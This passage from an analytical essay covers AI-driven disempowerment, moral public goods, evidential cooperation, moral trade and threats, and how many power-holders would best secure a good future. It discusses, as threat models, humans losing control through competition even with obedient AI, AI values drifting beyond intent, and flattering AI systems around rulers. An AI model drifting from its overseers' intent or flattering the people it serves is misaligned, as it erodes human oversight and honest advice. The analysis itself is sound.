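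One critic of Barnett accepts that the people who build advanced AI won't necessarily control it, but thinks most developers implicitly aim to control as much of the future as they can, and that this deliberate effort matters a lot. Barnett replies that nearly everybody wants to be rich, and that this amounts to the same aim on a smaller scale.

Barnett's argument works best for models that a company sells. Customers have no influence over a model that a company keeps to itself, and companies now withhold some of their most capable systems. OpenAI gives only a small group full access to Astra's hacking abilities, and in October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that rivals will beat it if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic may then be the most valuable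 user of Claude. If one company got far ahead this way, its customers would have no comparable alternative and would lose the influence that Barnett's argument relies on.

### Competition with nobody in charge

Competition could also go further than Barnett expects and take control away from both developers and buyers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any coup or rebellion, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

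"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that Olson's reasoning about rulers also applies to economies and cultures, which mostly serve people because they depend on them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to make things that people want and can afford. People also steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but such efforts also depend on people being needed.

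If AI replaces workers, people no longer receive most of the income. Companies that require human approval for each decision lose to companies that delegate to AI, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can then use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable but direct less and less of the economy, and a worse one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Duvenaud expects an outcome that nobody chose and that looks like growth for growth's sake.

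People's defences are vulnerable because they require every company to keep humans in charge of its main decisions at the same time. Suppose each of the five companies has a 90 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five will still be doing so after five years is 0.9^25, or about 7 per cent. Once one company delegates those decisions to AI and pulls ahead, the others will find it harder not to do the same.

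The argument assumes that competition is too fierce to allow companies any restraint, and in 2026 it was not. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training for weeks and remained among the leaders. Founders with a majority of votes can also accept lower profits than ordinary shareholders would tolerate. This freedom might shrink as the companies' commitments to suppliers grow, or as a rival state catches up. While it lasts, the values of the people who control the companies still determine how it is used.

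Obedient AI could also help, since AI advisers could forecast these effects, warn people in time and help them agree on limits. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it will be enough, because people have often seen a disaster coming and failed to agree on how to stop it, as before the First World War. Governments may also keep the most obedient systems for themselves and give citizens versions that won't help organise a serious protest.

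Barnett also expects the values of AI systems to drift, in the long run, beyond what anyone intended. He thinks people could still do well if property rights hold and they stay rich, even as their share of the economy shrinks. A small share of a vastly larger economy would be plenty for someone whose wants level off, but for someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what the AI systems did with the rest. Property rights must also be enforced by a state, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to stop relying on their citizens.

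## Many owners who each care a little about the same cause

If property rights hold and ownership stays wide, thousands or billions of people could own the galaxies between them. Even if most of these people are about as selfish as people are today, they might not use the galaxies mostly for selfish ends, because people who would each refuse to give anything alone may all vote for a rule that makes everyone give.

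### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so the nobles receive about 90 per cent of all income. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined.

A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But each noble cares a million times as much about himself as about any one peasant, so giving a coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, and he keeps it. If the king instead proposes to take one coin from each of the thousand nobles and give the money to the peasants, each noble still loses one coin, but the peasants receive a thousand, which he values as much as ten coins of his own. All the nobles therefore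 support the tax.

To see how high a tax they would support, let t be the share of each noble's income that the king takes. The nobles start with ten times the peasants' total income, so the tax multiplies a noble's income by 1 − t and a peasant's by 1 + 10t. The noble prefers the tax to no tax if

(1 − t)(1 + 10t) > 1

which is true of every rate below 90 per cent. Christiano says the nobles prefer a 90 per cent tax, but that is really the break-even point, the "highest tax a noble is willing to pay" that IssaRice, in *Moral public goods example*, sets out to calculate. The rate they would like best is 45 per cent, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes.

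Relieving the peasants' poverty is a moral public good for the nobles, because each wants it a little but none would pay for it alone. An ordinary public good, such as a street lamp, is useful to each person who pays for it. The tax gives the nobles only a kingdom they like better, and a noble who dodged the tax would get that too.

Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who thought that if nearly everyone wants the hungry fed, someone kind will feed them without the state's help.

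The result depends on the numbers. With a hundred nobles instead of a thousand, a coin from every noble would be worth exactly one coin to each of them, so they would want no tax. When readers objected that no real society looks like this kingdom, Christiano offered an example with a billion rich people and a billion poor ones. Each rich person cares five times as much about himself as about all the poor together, and a dollar does a poor person a hundred times as much good as it does a rich one. A lone gift of one dollar is then worth a fifty-millionth of a dollar to the giver, but a dollar from every rich person is worth twenty dollars to each of them.

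### How many owners it takes

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this reasoning to the cosmic endowment. Suppose a power-holder values an outcome at

x + m·g

where x is what he spends on his private wants, g is what everybody together spends on the shared cause, and m is what a unit spent on the cause is worth to him. Because m is less than 1, he gives nothing when he acts alone. If N equal holders bind themselves to give together, each gives up one unit and the cause receives N units, which each of them values at N·m. They all gain if

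N·m > 1

If m is 0.0001, the pact needs more than 10,000 members. A million holders would each be a hundred times better off, by their own standards, if they all gave everything. A sole ruler with the same values would give nothing, because N would be 1.

| Equal holders | Value each must place on a unit for the cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 |
| 24 | more than 0.042 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.0001 |
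| 1 million | more than 0.000001 |
| 8 billion | more than 0.000000000125 |

The two dozen people who can choose the boards of the leading AI companies would therefore each have to value the cause more than about 4 per cent as much as their private wants. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people will value private wants a few thousand or a few million times as much as a shared cause, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion.

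Forethought also works through an example that includes ordinary comfort. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values an outcome at

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g

Here x is what he spends on comfort, y is what he spends on a private want that never diminishes, such as simulated copies of himself, and g is everyone's total spending on a cause, such as new civilisations full of happy people.

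| Who decides | Comfort | Copies of themselves | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends $400 on comfort, the point at which another dollar of it is worth no more to him than a dollar of copies. When all ten billion people act together, everyone else gives a dollar for each dollar he gives, so the cause receives ten billion dollars. He values that at 0.05, twice what a dollar of copies is worth to him, so he stops buying copies and cuts his spending on comfort to $100.

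The ruler in this example gives nothing because one of his private wants is linear. If private wants weaken as they are met, as the satiation argument assumes, a sole owner can give much more. The man with a trillion units, for example, kept a million for his comfort and gave away the rest. If a million people with his values split that fortune equally, each has only the million units he would keep, so nobody gives anything. If they make a binding pact to give, each keeps one unit and together they give what the sole owner gave, so the pact only makes up for dividing the fortune.

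Large differences in wealth weaken the result. A member gains from a pact only if his contribution is less than m times the total the pact raises. Suppose that one man owns 90 per cent of everything, millions of people share the rest, and m is 0.0001 for all of them. He would contribute at most a ten-thousandth of the pact's total, so the cause would get at most about 10 per cent of all resources, however well the others cooperated.

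### Whether it matters how selfish people are

Forethought concludes that how selfish people are may matter less than which causes they share. In a pact among eight billion people, those who value the cause a hundredth as much as their private wants would give everything they had beyond what they needed for some comfort, and so would those who value it a ten-millionth as much. So even if Barnett is right that people will stay mostly selfish, the galaxies could still go to a good cause.

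This conclusion doesn't apply to someone who always gives away the same share of his income, as in the earlier formula ln(c) + a·ln(y). If a pact makes each unit of his giving, y, count N times, the second term becomes

a·ln(N·y) = a·ln(N) + a·ln(y)

The part that contains N is the same whatever he gives, so he keeps giving the same share. Forethought thinks people today behave much like this, since they rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they believed.

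The nobles' formula also uses logarithms, yet they vote for the tax because they care how well the peasants live, which depends on what all the nobles give. The man with the fixed share cares instead about his own giving. Real people are probably a mix of the two. Taxes that help the poor are popular, which suggests that many voters resemble the nobles, but many of those voters also expect to benefit from the taxes.

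Foreign aid is a cleaner test, because the voters who pay for it don't receive it. Christiano's reasoning implies that large countries should give a somewhat larger share of national income than small ones, since a tax in a large country raises more money for each dollar a voter pays. One of his readers found that the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden gave the largest shares, about 0.9 per cent each. Another reader replied that small countries vary more, so a few would probably top any such list. But governments have also done little to bind one another to a common level of aid. They have a target of 0.7 per cent that nobody enforces. Christiano answered that international coordination is weak on most subjects, and agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid.

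### Free riders

Suppose a million holders join a pact with m at 0.0001. If everyone gives a unit, each ends up with 100 units' worth of value. A member who secretly keeps his unit ends up with 100.9999, which is the unit he kept plus the 99.9999 that the others' gifts are worth to him. He gains about 1 per cent by keeping it, but if everyone does the same, each ends up with 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people have to contribute something from cases where they have to hold back, as they do to limit pollution. Owners of galaxies could face both, since happy civilisations use resources and a ban on torture requires restraint. Factory farming already raises the problem of holding back. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (Barrett and Raskoff, 2023) observes that many people feel some pressure to change their diet when they learn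 how farm animals suffer. But a single shopper's restraint makes almost no difference to the industry.

Lighthouse keepers could recover some of their costs through harbour fees, which ships had to pay to get the full benefit of the light. But nobody can charge an owner for being glad that distant strangers are happy. Social pressure might work instead, but Forethought expects it to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and when m is 0.0001, a pact needs more than 10,000 people.

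An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people sign it. If it requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires 90 per cent, each person can hope the others will reach that without him. His signature changes the outcome only if the others are exactly one short, which is very unlikely in a large population.

Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if everyone decided at the same moment and signed with the same probability. With a thousand people and m at 0.01, the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people and m at 0.001, it takes effect 99 per cent of the time. If m falls to 0.00001, it almost never takes effect, although every signatory would pay one dollar for what he considers $900 of value. Forethought puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but solving its equation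 gives about 0.1 per cent, so Forethought may have misplaced a percentage sign.

Other voluntary schemes do little better. Organisers could pay signatories a small sum if the contract fails, but a free rider hopes it will succeed. They could match people's donations, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain kinds of one-round scheme cannot guarantee that everyone takes part. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in the previous round, might work better, but Forethought has studied them less.

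Advanced technology could also let owners cheat by altering their own minds. An owner who expected to be invited to a pact could make himself stop caring about the cause. The organisers would leave him out because he would refuse to contribute, and his former self would get what it wanted without giving anything. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund the cause. Organisers could announce beforehand that they would hold everyone to their former values, but then owners would rush to alter their values before the announcement.

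*Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano 2020) proposes a norm under which you contribute 100 times what you would personally gain if the cause received 1 per cent more funding. If the cause now has G units, 1 per cent more is worth 0.01·m·G to you, so you contribute m·G. When N people do this, the new total is N·m·G. Each round therefore multiplies the funding by N·m, so funding grows until people run out of money if N·m is above 1 and shrinks towards nothing if it is below. Funding grows under the same condition that makes a pact worthwhile, and nobody has to negotiate, but people still have to follow the norm when they would rather not.

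### Taxes across galaxies

Forethought was at first hopeful about voluntary contracts, but came to think that governments with the power to tax are the best available solution. The drawback is that people must pay for causes they don't care about. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also predicts that democratic institutions will be able to keep supplying public goods in the far future, and argues for adapting them instead of inventing radically new ones.

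A tax may need less force than this suggests. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) contrasts two views of why people pay taxes. The common view is that the state can compel them to. The other is that they pay willingly in return for public goods and institutions they consider legitimate. If the second view is partly right, a government could fund a popular cause without watching every taxpayer.

Distance is a harder problem, because if star systems are easy to defend, an owner who has settled a distant galaxy can stop paying the tax. The government would have to collect it before the ships leave, or build the obligation to pay into the AI systems that go with them. The second method could make the tax permanent even if it turns out to be a bad one.

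Having many governments would bring back the problem a single government solves. Suppose m is a billionth. In one state of eight billion people, N·m is 8 and the citizens gain by taxing themselves. If there are instead a thousand independent states of eight million citizens, N·m is 0.008 in each, and each state waits for the others to pay. Christiano makes a similar point about aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send about 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, but everybody would prefer a treaty committing every rich country to 50 per cent.

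### Bad causes, narrow causes and too many causes

The condition N·m > 1 also applies to cruel causes. In the survey about hell, more than a tenth of respondents in every country favoured eternal punishment. If a tenth of eight billion people really wanted that, a pact to pay for it would benefit its members as long as each valued a unit of punishment at just over a billionth of a unit of private spending. An elected government gives some protection, because a minority that size can't vote to spend everyone's taxes on its cause. Perfect voluntary contracts would give none, since the members would be spending their own money.

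Success could also be worse than failure even if it involved no cruelty. If people agreed to leave most galaxies as nature reserves, those galaxies would be nearly worthless on the total view, whereas selfish owners might have filled them with copies of themselves who enjoyed life. Forethought doubts that such cases will dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It also mentions that someone who can threaten to create a thing ten billion people hate can make demands on all of them at once. People who care mostly about preventing suffering would bear much of the risk from such threats and get less of the benefit.

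People may also prefer to cooperate with those who resemble them. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a unit spent on copies of himself at 1, on his nation at 0.01 and on the good of everyone at 0.0001. Of ten billion people, one billion share his nation and outlook. A pact with these compatriots multiplies his unit by a billion, which makes it worth 10 million to him. A pact with all of humanity multiplies it by ten billion but is worth only 1 million to him, so he chooses the nation. Even a cause that all humans share could be too narrow if they favoured minds like their own over stranger ones that would get more out of life. Moral realists have some reason to expect better, since many people may care at least slightly about whatever is objectively best.

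Pacts are unnecessary if everyone has the same values and impossible if people have nothing in common, but they can fail even when people have a lot in common. Suppose that eight billion people all want to create happy beings but divide evenly into a million camps over what happiness is. Each camp has 8,000 members, so at m = 0.0001 its N·m is 0.8 and it does nothing. With a hundred thousand camps, N·m would be 8 and every camp would fund its own version. The 20 or 50 open questions that could separate two classical utilitarians are more than enough to produce a million camps, unless people would settle for a version that isn't quite theirs. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that a good cause is more likely to reach critical mass when there are more power-holders, though the best number of power-holders depends on other things too.

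### Owners who will never meet

Forethought makes one argument that would apply even to a sole ruler. The universe may be so large that it contains enormous numbers of other rulers who face the same choice and reason about it in much the same way. The ruler can't influence them, because they are too far away for any signal to reach. But if he decides to fund a cause they all share, that is evidence that they are deciding the same thing, and if he spends everything on himself, they are probably doing that too. Acting on such evidence is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

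Whether the evidence should affect his choice depends on an old dispute in decision theory. In the standard puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

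The philosopher David Lewis objected that the evidential theory has people managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They reason that to know how well an act would turn out for you, you need only consider the worlds in which you perform it, and in those worlds the closed box is probably full.

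A ruler who accepts the evidential theory multiplies m by

(correlated agents who share the cause) ÷ (correlated agents who share his private wants)

Suppose m is 0.0001, and his choice is evidence about what a million rulers who share the cause will choose, including ten exact copies of him who also share his private wants. The ratio of the million to the ten is 100,000, and m times that ratio is 10, so he gives. If his choice is only 1 per cent as informative about the others as about his copies, the ratio falls to about 1,000 and the product to 0.1, so he keeps everything. If the others number a hundred million, the product returns to about 10, even at 1 per cent. Forethought suggests that the true multiplier could exceed 10^30.

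This would solve two of the problems with ordinary pacts. Free riding would stop being attractive, because a ruler who keeps his unit learns from his own choice that the others are probably keeping theirs. And if one person held all the power on Earth, the number of cooperators would fall, but not by much. The shared cause would have to appeal to aliens and AI systems as well as humans. That might make it more impartial, but it might also reduce the cause to things useful to any civilisation, such as survival and growth.

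*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections, presents the argument as combining two fairly plausible ideas, a large world and a non-causal decision theory. The objections that seem strongest to me accept both. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* grants that anyone should cooperate this way in theory. But to act on it, a person would need counterparts whose values differ from their own, and would have to find out what those values are, how common each is, and what to do about them.

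DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, questions the ratio. He sketches a model in which agents' decisions correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't, and he doubts that the argument should guide humans or early AI systems. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding go together. If our ruler's choice were evidence only about his ten exact copies, the top and bottom of the ratio would both be ten. That would leave only m, which is below 1, so the ruler would spend everything on himself.

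## Owners with different moral views who trade

A pact to fund a shared cause needs members who want the same thing, but owners with different goals can still trade favours. Forethought considers such trades the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one.

### A vegetarian and a donor

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty abroad, and eats meat because he finds it convenient and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience, and poor people get several hundred dollars a year. Victoria pays a modest sum and roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone.

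People occasionally make such deals. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes passing up meat he would otherwise have eaten so that a vegan friend could have some cheese.

Ord defines moral trade as any trade that depends on a difference in moral views. This also covers Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, even though the stranger only wants the money.

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and she can't know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. To deter cheating, each of them can deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. But no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. Partly for this reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could ever bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy, which would prevent cheating. But an owner could still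 demand payment for sparing a beautiful nebula that he never meant to touch.

### One galaxy for some and the rest for others

Suppose most people want a familiar kind of good life in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible, wherever it is. Forethought suggests that the first group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they want. The utilitarians would give up only the Milky Way, which produces about a billionth of the starlight within reach.

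The utilitarians could get this deal even if they started with little. Suppose they own 1 per cent of every galaxy and the majority owns the rest. They offer their share of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of every other galaxy. The majority then owns all of the one galaxy it cares about, and the utilitarians have almost a hundred times as much as before.

The majority gains much less than the utilitarians do, so it may hold out for better terms. For example, it could demand that nobody in the distant galaxies does anything it finds repugnant. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would be satisfied with that, because they only need their own part of the universe to be as they like it and the rest to be free of moral horrors.

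Owners can also trade because they want different materials, want resources at different times, or accept different levels of risk. One group might want rocky planets warm enough to live on, while another has no use for planets. People who want to help those alive today might give up distant galaxies for resources they can use now. It may be impossible to tell whether aliens have already settled a remote galaxy, so a cautious owner might sell his claim to somebody willing to take the risk. Forethought mostly imagines people trading such claims before anyone has settled much of space.

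*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that moral trade matters only if some people, but not all, have correct moral views and those people have significant power, and it suggests that this combination may be unlikely. But it seems quite likely to me that some people will be right and others wrong, and the utilitarians in the example needed only 1 per cent, though they also needed the majority to have no use for distant galaxies.

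### When both sides want every galaxy

If the majority had even a weak desire for something they value in proportion to its quantity, such as monuments or copies of themselves, they would compete for the distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, list this among the main obstacles to trade.

Two owners whose wants are linear and don't depend on place or time have little to trade, because one can gain galaxies only if the other loses them. Neither prefers near galaxies to far ones, or early use to late. Neither will accept fewer galaxies on average to avoid a gamble, because each values a one-in-two chance of 200 galaxies exactly as much as a certain 100.

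They could still gain from something that satisfies both of them at once. One might care only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each puts in one unit of resources, and a unit spent on this society is worth h to each of them, where a unit spent entirely on his own aim is worth 1. Each gives up 1 and gets 2h, so both gain if

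h > 1/2

If h is 0.9, each owner gets 1.8 for every unit he puts in. But if the most blissful minds have almost no room for wisdom, h might be 0.1, and the owners do better by keeping their resources separate. Forethought thinks the best use of resources on a linear view is probably so specific that a compromise would rarely help.

Views that look similar can be the hardest to combine. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other.

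Linear owners can at least agree not to fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups competing for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. If two equal sides fought a war that destroyed a tenth of what they wanted, each would get 45 per cent on average, but if they divided it peacefully, each would get 50 per cent.

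The timing of a bargain could also matter. Forethought suggests that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from modest comfort and security. Once they are very rich, it expects their remaining wants to be linear, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and nobody will be able to satisfy those wants with a small share.

### What the altruists could buy

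How much altruists get then depends on how many other people have linear wants. Forethought guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. For example, if 1 in 1,000 people is an altruist, then 1 in 100 people with linear wants is. If wealth is divided equally, altruists own 0.1 per cent of everything. But if everyone with linear wants bids for distant galaxies and nobody else does, altruists get about 1 per cent of those galaxies.

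That tenfold advantage is possible only if at most a tenth of the population has linear wants. Otherwise, even if every altruist has them, altruists can't be ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If wealth and reflection gave half of all people linear wants, the advantage would be at most twofold, and altruists would get no more than 0.2 per cent of the distant galaxies. If everyone had linear wants, altruists would have no advantage.

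The guess also covers altruists of every kind. If altruists got 1 per cent of the distant galaxies and were evenly divided among 20 incompatible ideas of the good, each idea would get 0.05 per cent.

However, Forethought points out that altruists could pay other owners to treat digital minds better instead of spending everything on galaxies. The monument-builder described earlier would lose about 5 per cent of his monuments by switching to contented workers, so one unit of resources would compensate him for switching 20 units' worth of production. Altruists with 1 per cent of all resources could therefore improve conditions across about a fifth of all production, although they would have nothing left for creating happy minds themselves.

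### Threats

An owner who knows that other people will pay him to stop acting cruelly has a reason to start. Ord gives a mild example, in which someone who thinks animals have no moral value starts eating meat, hoping that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse.

Owners can't protect themselves so easily from someone who makes a threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources. After an ordinary trade, each party prefers the result to never having met the other, but Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed, whether he gives in or not.

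Alice may need very few resources to threaten Bob. If she can spend one unit on something he considers as bad as losing 100 units, he would rather give her 99 than let it happen. Unbreakable contracts would help blackmailers as well as honest traders, because Alice could use one to bind herself to act if Bob doesn't pay. If she knew that he would always refuse on principle, she would gain nothing by threatening him. But if she bound herself because she wrongly expected him to pay, she would carry out the threat.

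Forethought notes that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples even if nobody carried out a threat.

Suppose that a share f of all resources goes on carrying out threats, and that a unit spent this way does w times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. If people spend everything else well, the total is

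(1 − f) − w·f

If f is 1 per cent and w is 1, the total is 0.98, which is 2 per cent less than the value of the best possible future. If w is 100 instead, the total is slightly below zero, so Forethought concludes that such a future would be worse than nothing. The total is zero when f is 1/(1 + w), which is one half if w is 1, about 9 per cent if w is 10, and about 0.1 per cent if w is 1,000.

Nobody knows what f would be. Little public research on threats exists, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. Laws against blackmail are an obvious remedy, but Forethought notes that current laws don't cover every threat of this kind. The line between a threat and a hard bargain may also be difficult to define. If Alice kept animals cruelly and asked Bob to pay for better conditions, a court would have to work out her motive. She would be offering an ordinary moral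 trade if she kept them that way because it was cheaper, but threatening him if she did it only to make him pay.

### Which moral views could still get what they want

Whether trade leads to a nearly best future depends on how good and bad add up under the correct moral view. On some views, value has an upper limit, so more good eventually makes no difference, while on others twice as much good is always twice as good. Forethought considers the main possibilities, assuming that people trade and that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

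| The correct view | If some threats are carried out | If there are no threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, with bad subtracted from good at similar weight | Nearly best future likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, with bad weighing much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling on good, with bad counted separately | Unlikely, perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| No ceiling, with good and bad at similar weight | Uncertain, and unlikely if rivals want the same resources for other ends | Much the same |
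| No ceiling, with bad weighing much more | Unlikely | Still doubtful |

In the first row, the universe is big enough to offset the misery from carried-out threats. If one galaxy of happy people is enough to reach the ceiling, people can create thousands of times as much good as they need, so they still reach it after subtracting that misery.

This doesn't work if the view counts good and bad separately. Suppose good can add at most 100 points and bad can take away at most 100. With billions of galaxies in use, both could reach their limits, and the total would be zero. If bad has no limit, the total could be far below zero. Someone with this view should care much more about preventing threats than about gaining extra galaxies.

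Forethought is very unsure which view is correct. According to most of the views it considers, the outcome is bad if people carry out threats, so it recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

### What a majority can forbid

A government strong enough to stop blackmail could also stop people from doing harmless things they value. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelics. Most rich countries criminalize distributing them, although they arguably do little harm to society and a minority of people value them highly. A future majority might likewise forbid the kinds of mind or experience that matter most on the correct moral view, simply because it found them strange.

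A vote measures how many people want something, but not how much they want it. Suppose 90 voters would each give up at most one unit to ban an activity, and ten would each give up as much as 1,000 to keep it. The ban passes by 90 votes to ten, even though the losers care far more in total. If the ten could buy an exemption, they could pay every opponent two units, 180 in all, and everyone would be better off.

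Politicians already make deals like this with votes. Ord describes an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the policy she cares about most. A minority can do this only while the majority needs its votes. Constitutional rights would better protect a minority against a permanent majority, but they might also protect people who wanted to do something cruel.

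### The best number of power-holders

More power-holders make it more likely that one has good values and can trade with the rest, but also that one is dangerous. *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that the best number is about 10,000 to 1,000,000, judged only by the chance of a nearly best future. Forethought based this range on several simple models and says it depends heavily on guesses.

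One model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and spend most of their resources on them. "Rivals" want distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers" want only the Milky Way and its neighbours. After an auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future therefore achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves roughly none of that value.

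Forethought estimates that between one in a million and one in four people would become a bodhisattva. It gets these figures by multiplying the chances that someone is committed enough to doing good (0.1 to 50 per cent), reflects in the right way (10 to 50 per cent) and starts with the right intuitions (1 to 100 per cent).

If p is the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q is the proportion of rivals, and N power-holders are chosen at random, the expected value is

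p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The second column of the table uses this formula with p and q both set to one in 10,000. The third column adds "destroyers", who make up one person in a million. Any one of them would reduce the value of everything to zero, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space.

| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
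|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 24 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0% |

If two dozen people held power, roughly the number who can choose the boards of the leading AI companies, the future would have about 0.25 per cent of its possible value.

In this model, having more owners helps only because they can trade. Without trade, a single random ruler would have a one-in-10,000 chance of using everything well, and a million random owners would on average use one ten-thousandth of everything well, so the expected value is the same. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary made this point, and MacAskill agreed. Concentrating power makes the outcome more variable, which lowers the expected value only if the first 1 per cent of power in good hands is worth more than each later 1 per cent.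 Moorhouse added that the number of people who might do great harm could also grow with the number of owners.

In another of Forethought's models, a pact to support a shared cause is worthwhile only if enough people join. Forethought expects that having more than about a million people would add little to the gain from such pacts, because it doubts that many people would value a cause less than a millionth as much as their private wants.

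Other people can also improve a power-holder's values. Forethought worries that a sole ruler would live among flatterers who depend on him for everything and wouldn't argue hard for values he doesn't share. A small group that already agrees on everything could have the same problem. Equals with different views could challenge one another, and going from one power-holder to tens or hundreds would bring most of this benefit. The benefit would disappear if each of them withdrew into a circle of admirers and flattering AI systems.

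Each additional power-holder, up to about 10,000, also makes it more likely that someone will notice a moral idea that everyone else has missed. That person might already hold the idea, or might have AI systems search millions of value systems for anything worth adopting.

### How far the number moves

The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end, because it depends on the risk that one power-holder could destroy everything. Without that risk, outcomes in these models don't get worse as the number of power-holders grows. The benefits level off, so a billion power-holders would do as well as a million. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy everything, because the others would probably see the danger and demand safeguards.

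If destroyers can act, the best number is approximately

ln(1 + (p + q)/d) ÷ (p + q)

where d is the proportion of destroyers.

| Bodhisattvas and rivals, each | Destroyers | Best number of power-holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 27,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 550,000 |

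Making bodhisattvas and rivals 10,000 times rarer raises the best number about a thousandfold, while making destroyers that much rarer raises it only ninefold. So the answer depends mostly on how common people with linear moral wants are, and Forethought's own estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges over a factor of 250,000.

The chance that destroyers can act at all matters too. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent and one person in a million is a destroyer. Eight billion power-holders would include about 8,000 destroyers, so sharing power with everyone would lose about a tenth of the expected value. That loss matters, but it is far smaller than the loss from having only a few dozen power-holders.

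This model gives less reason to want many power-holders if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the benefit of adding people levels off after a few dozen, and the future achieves only about 0.1 per cent of its possible value. The case for having more power-holders than that then depends on shared causes and better reflection.

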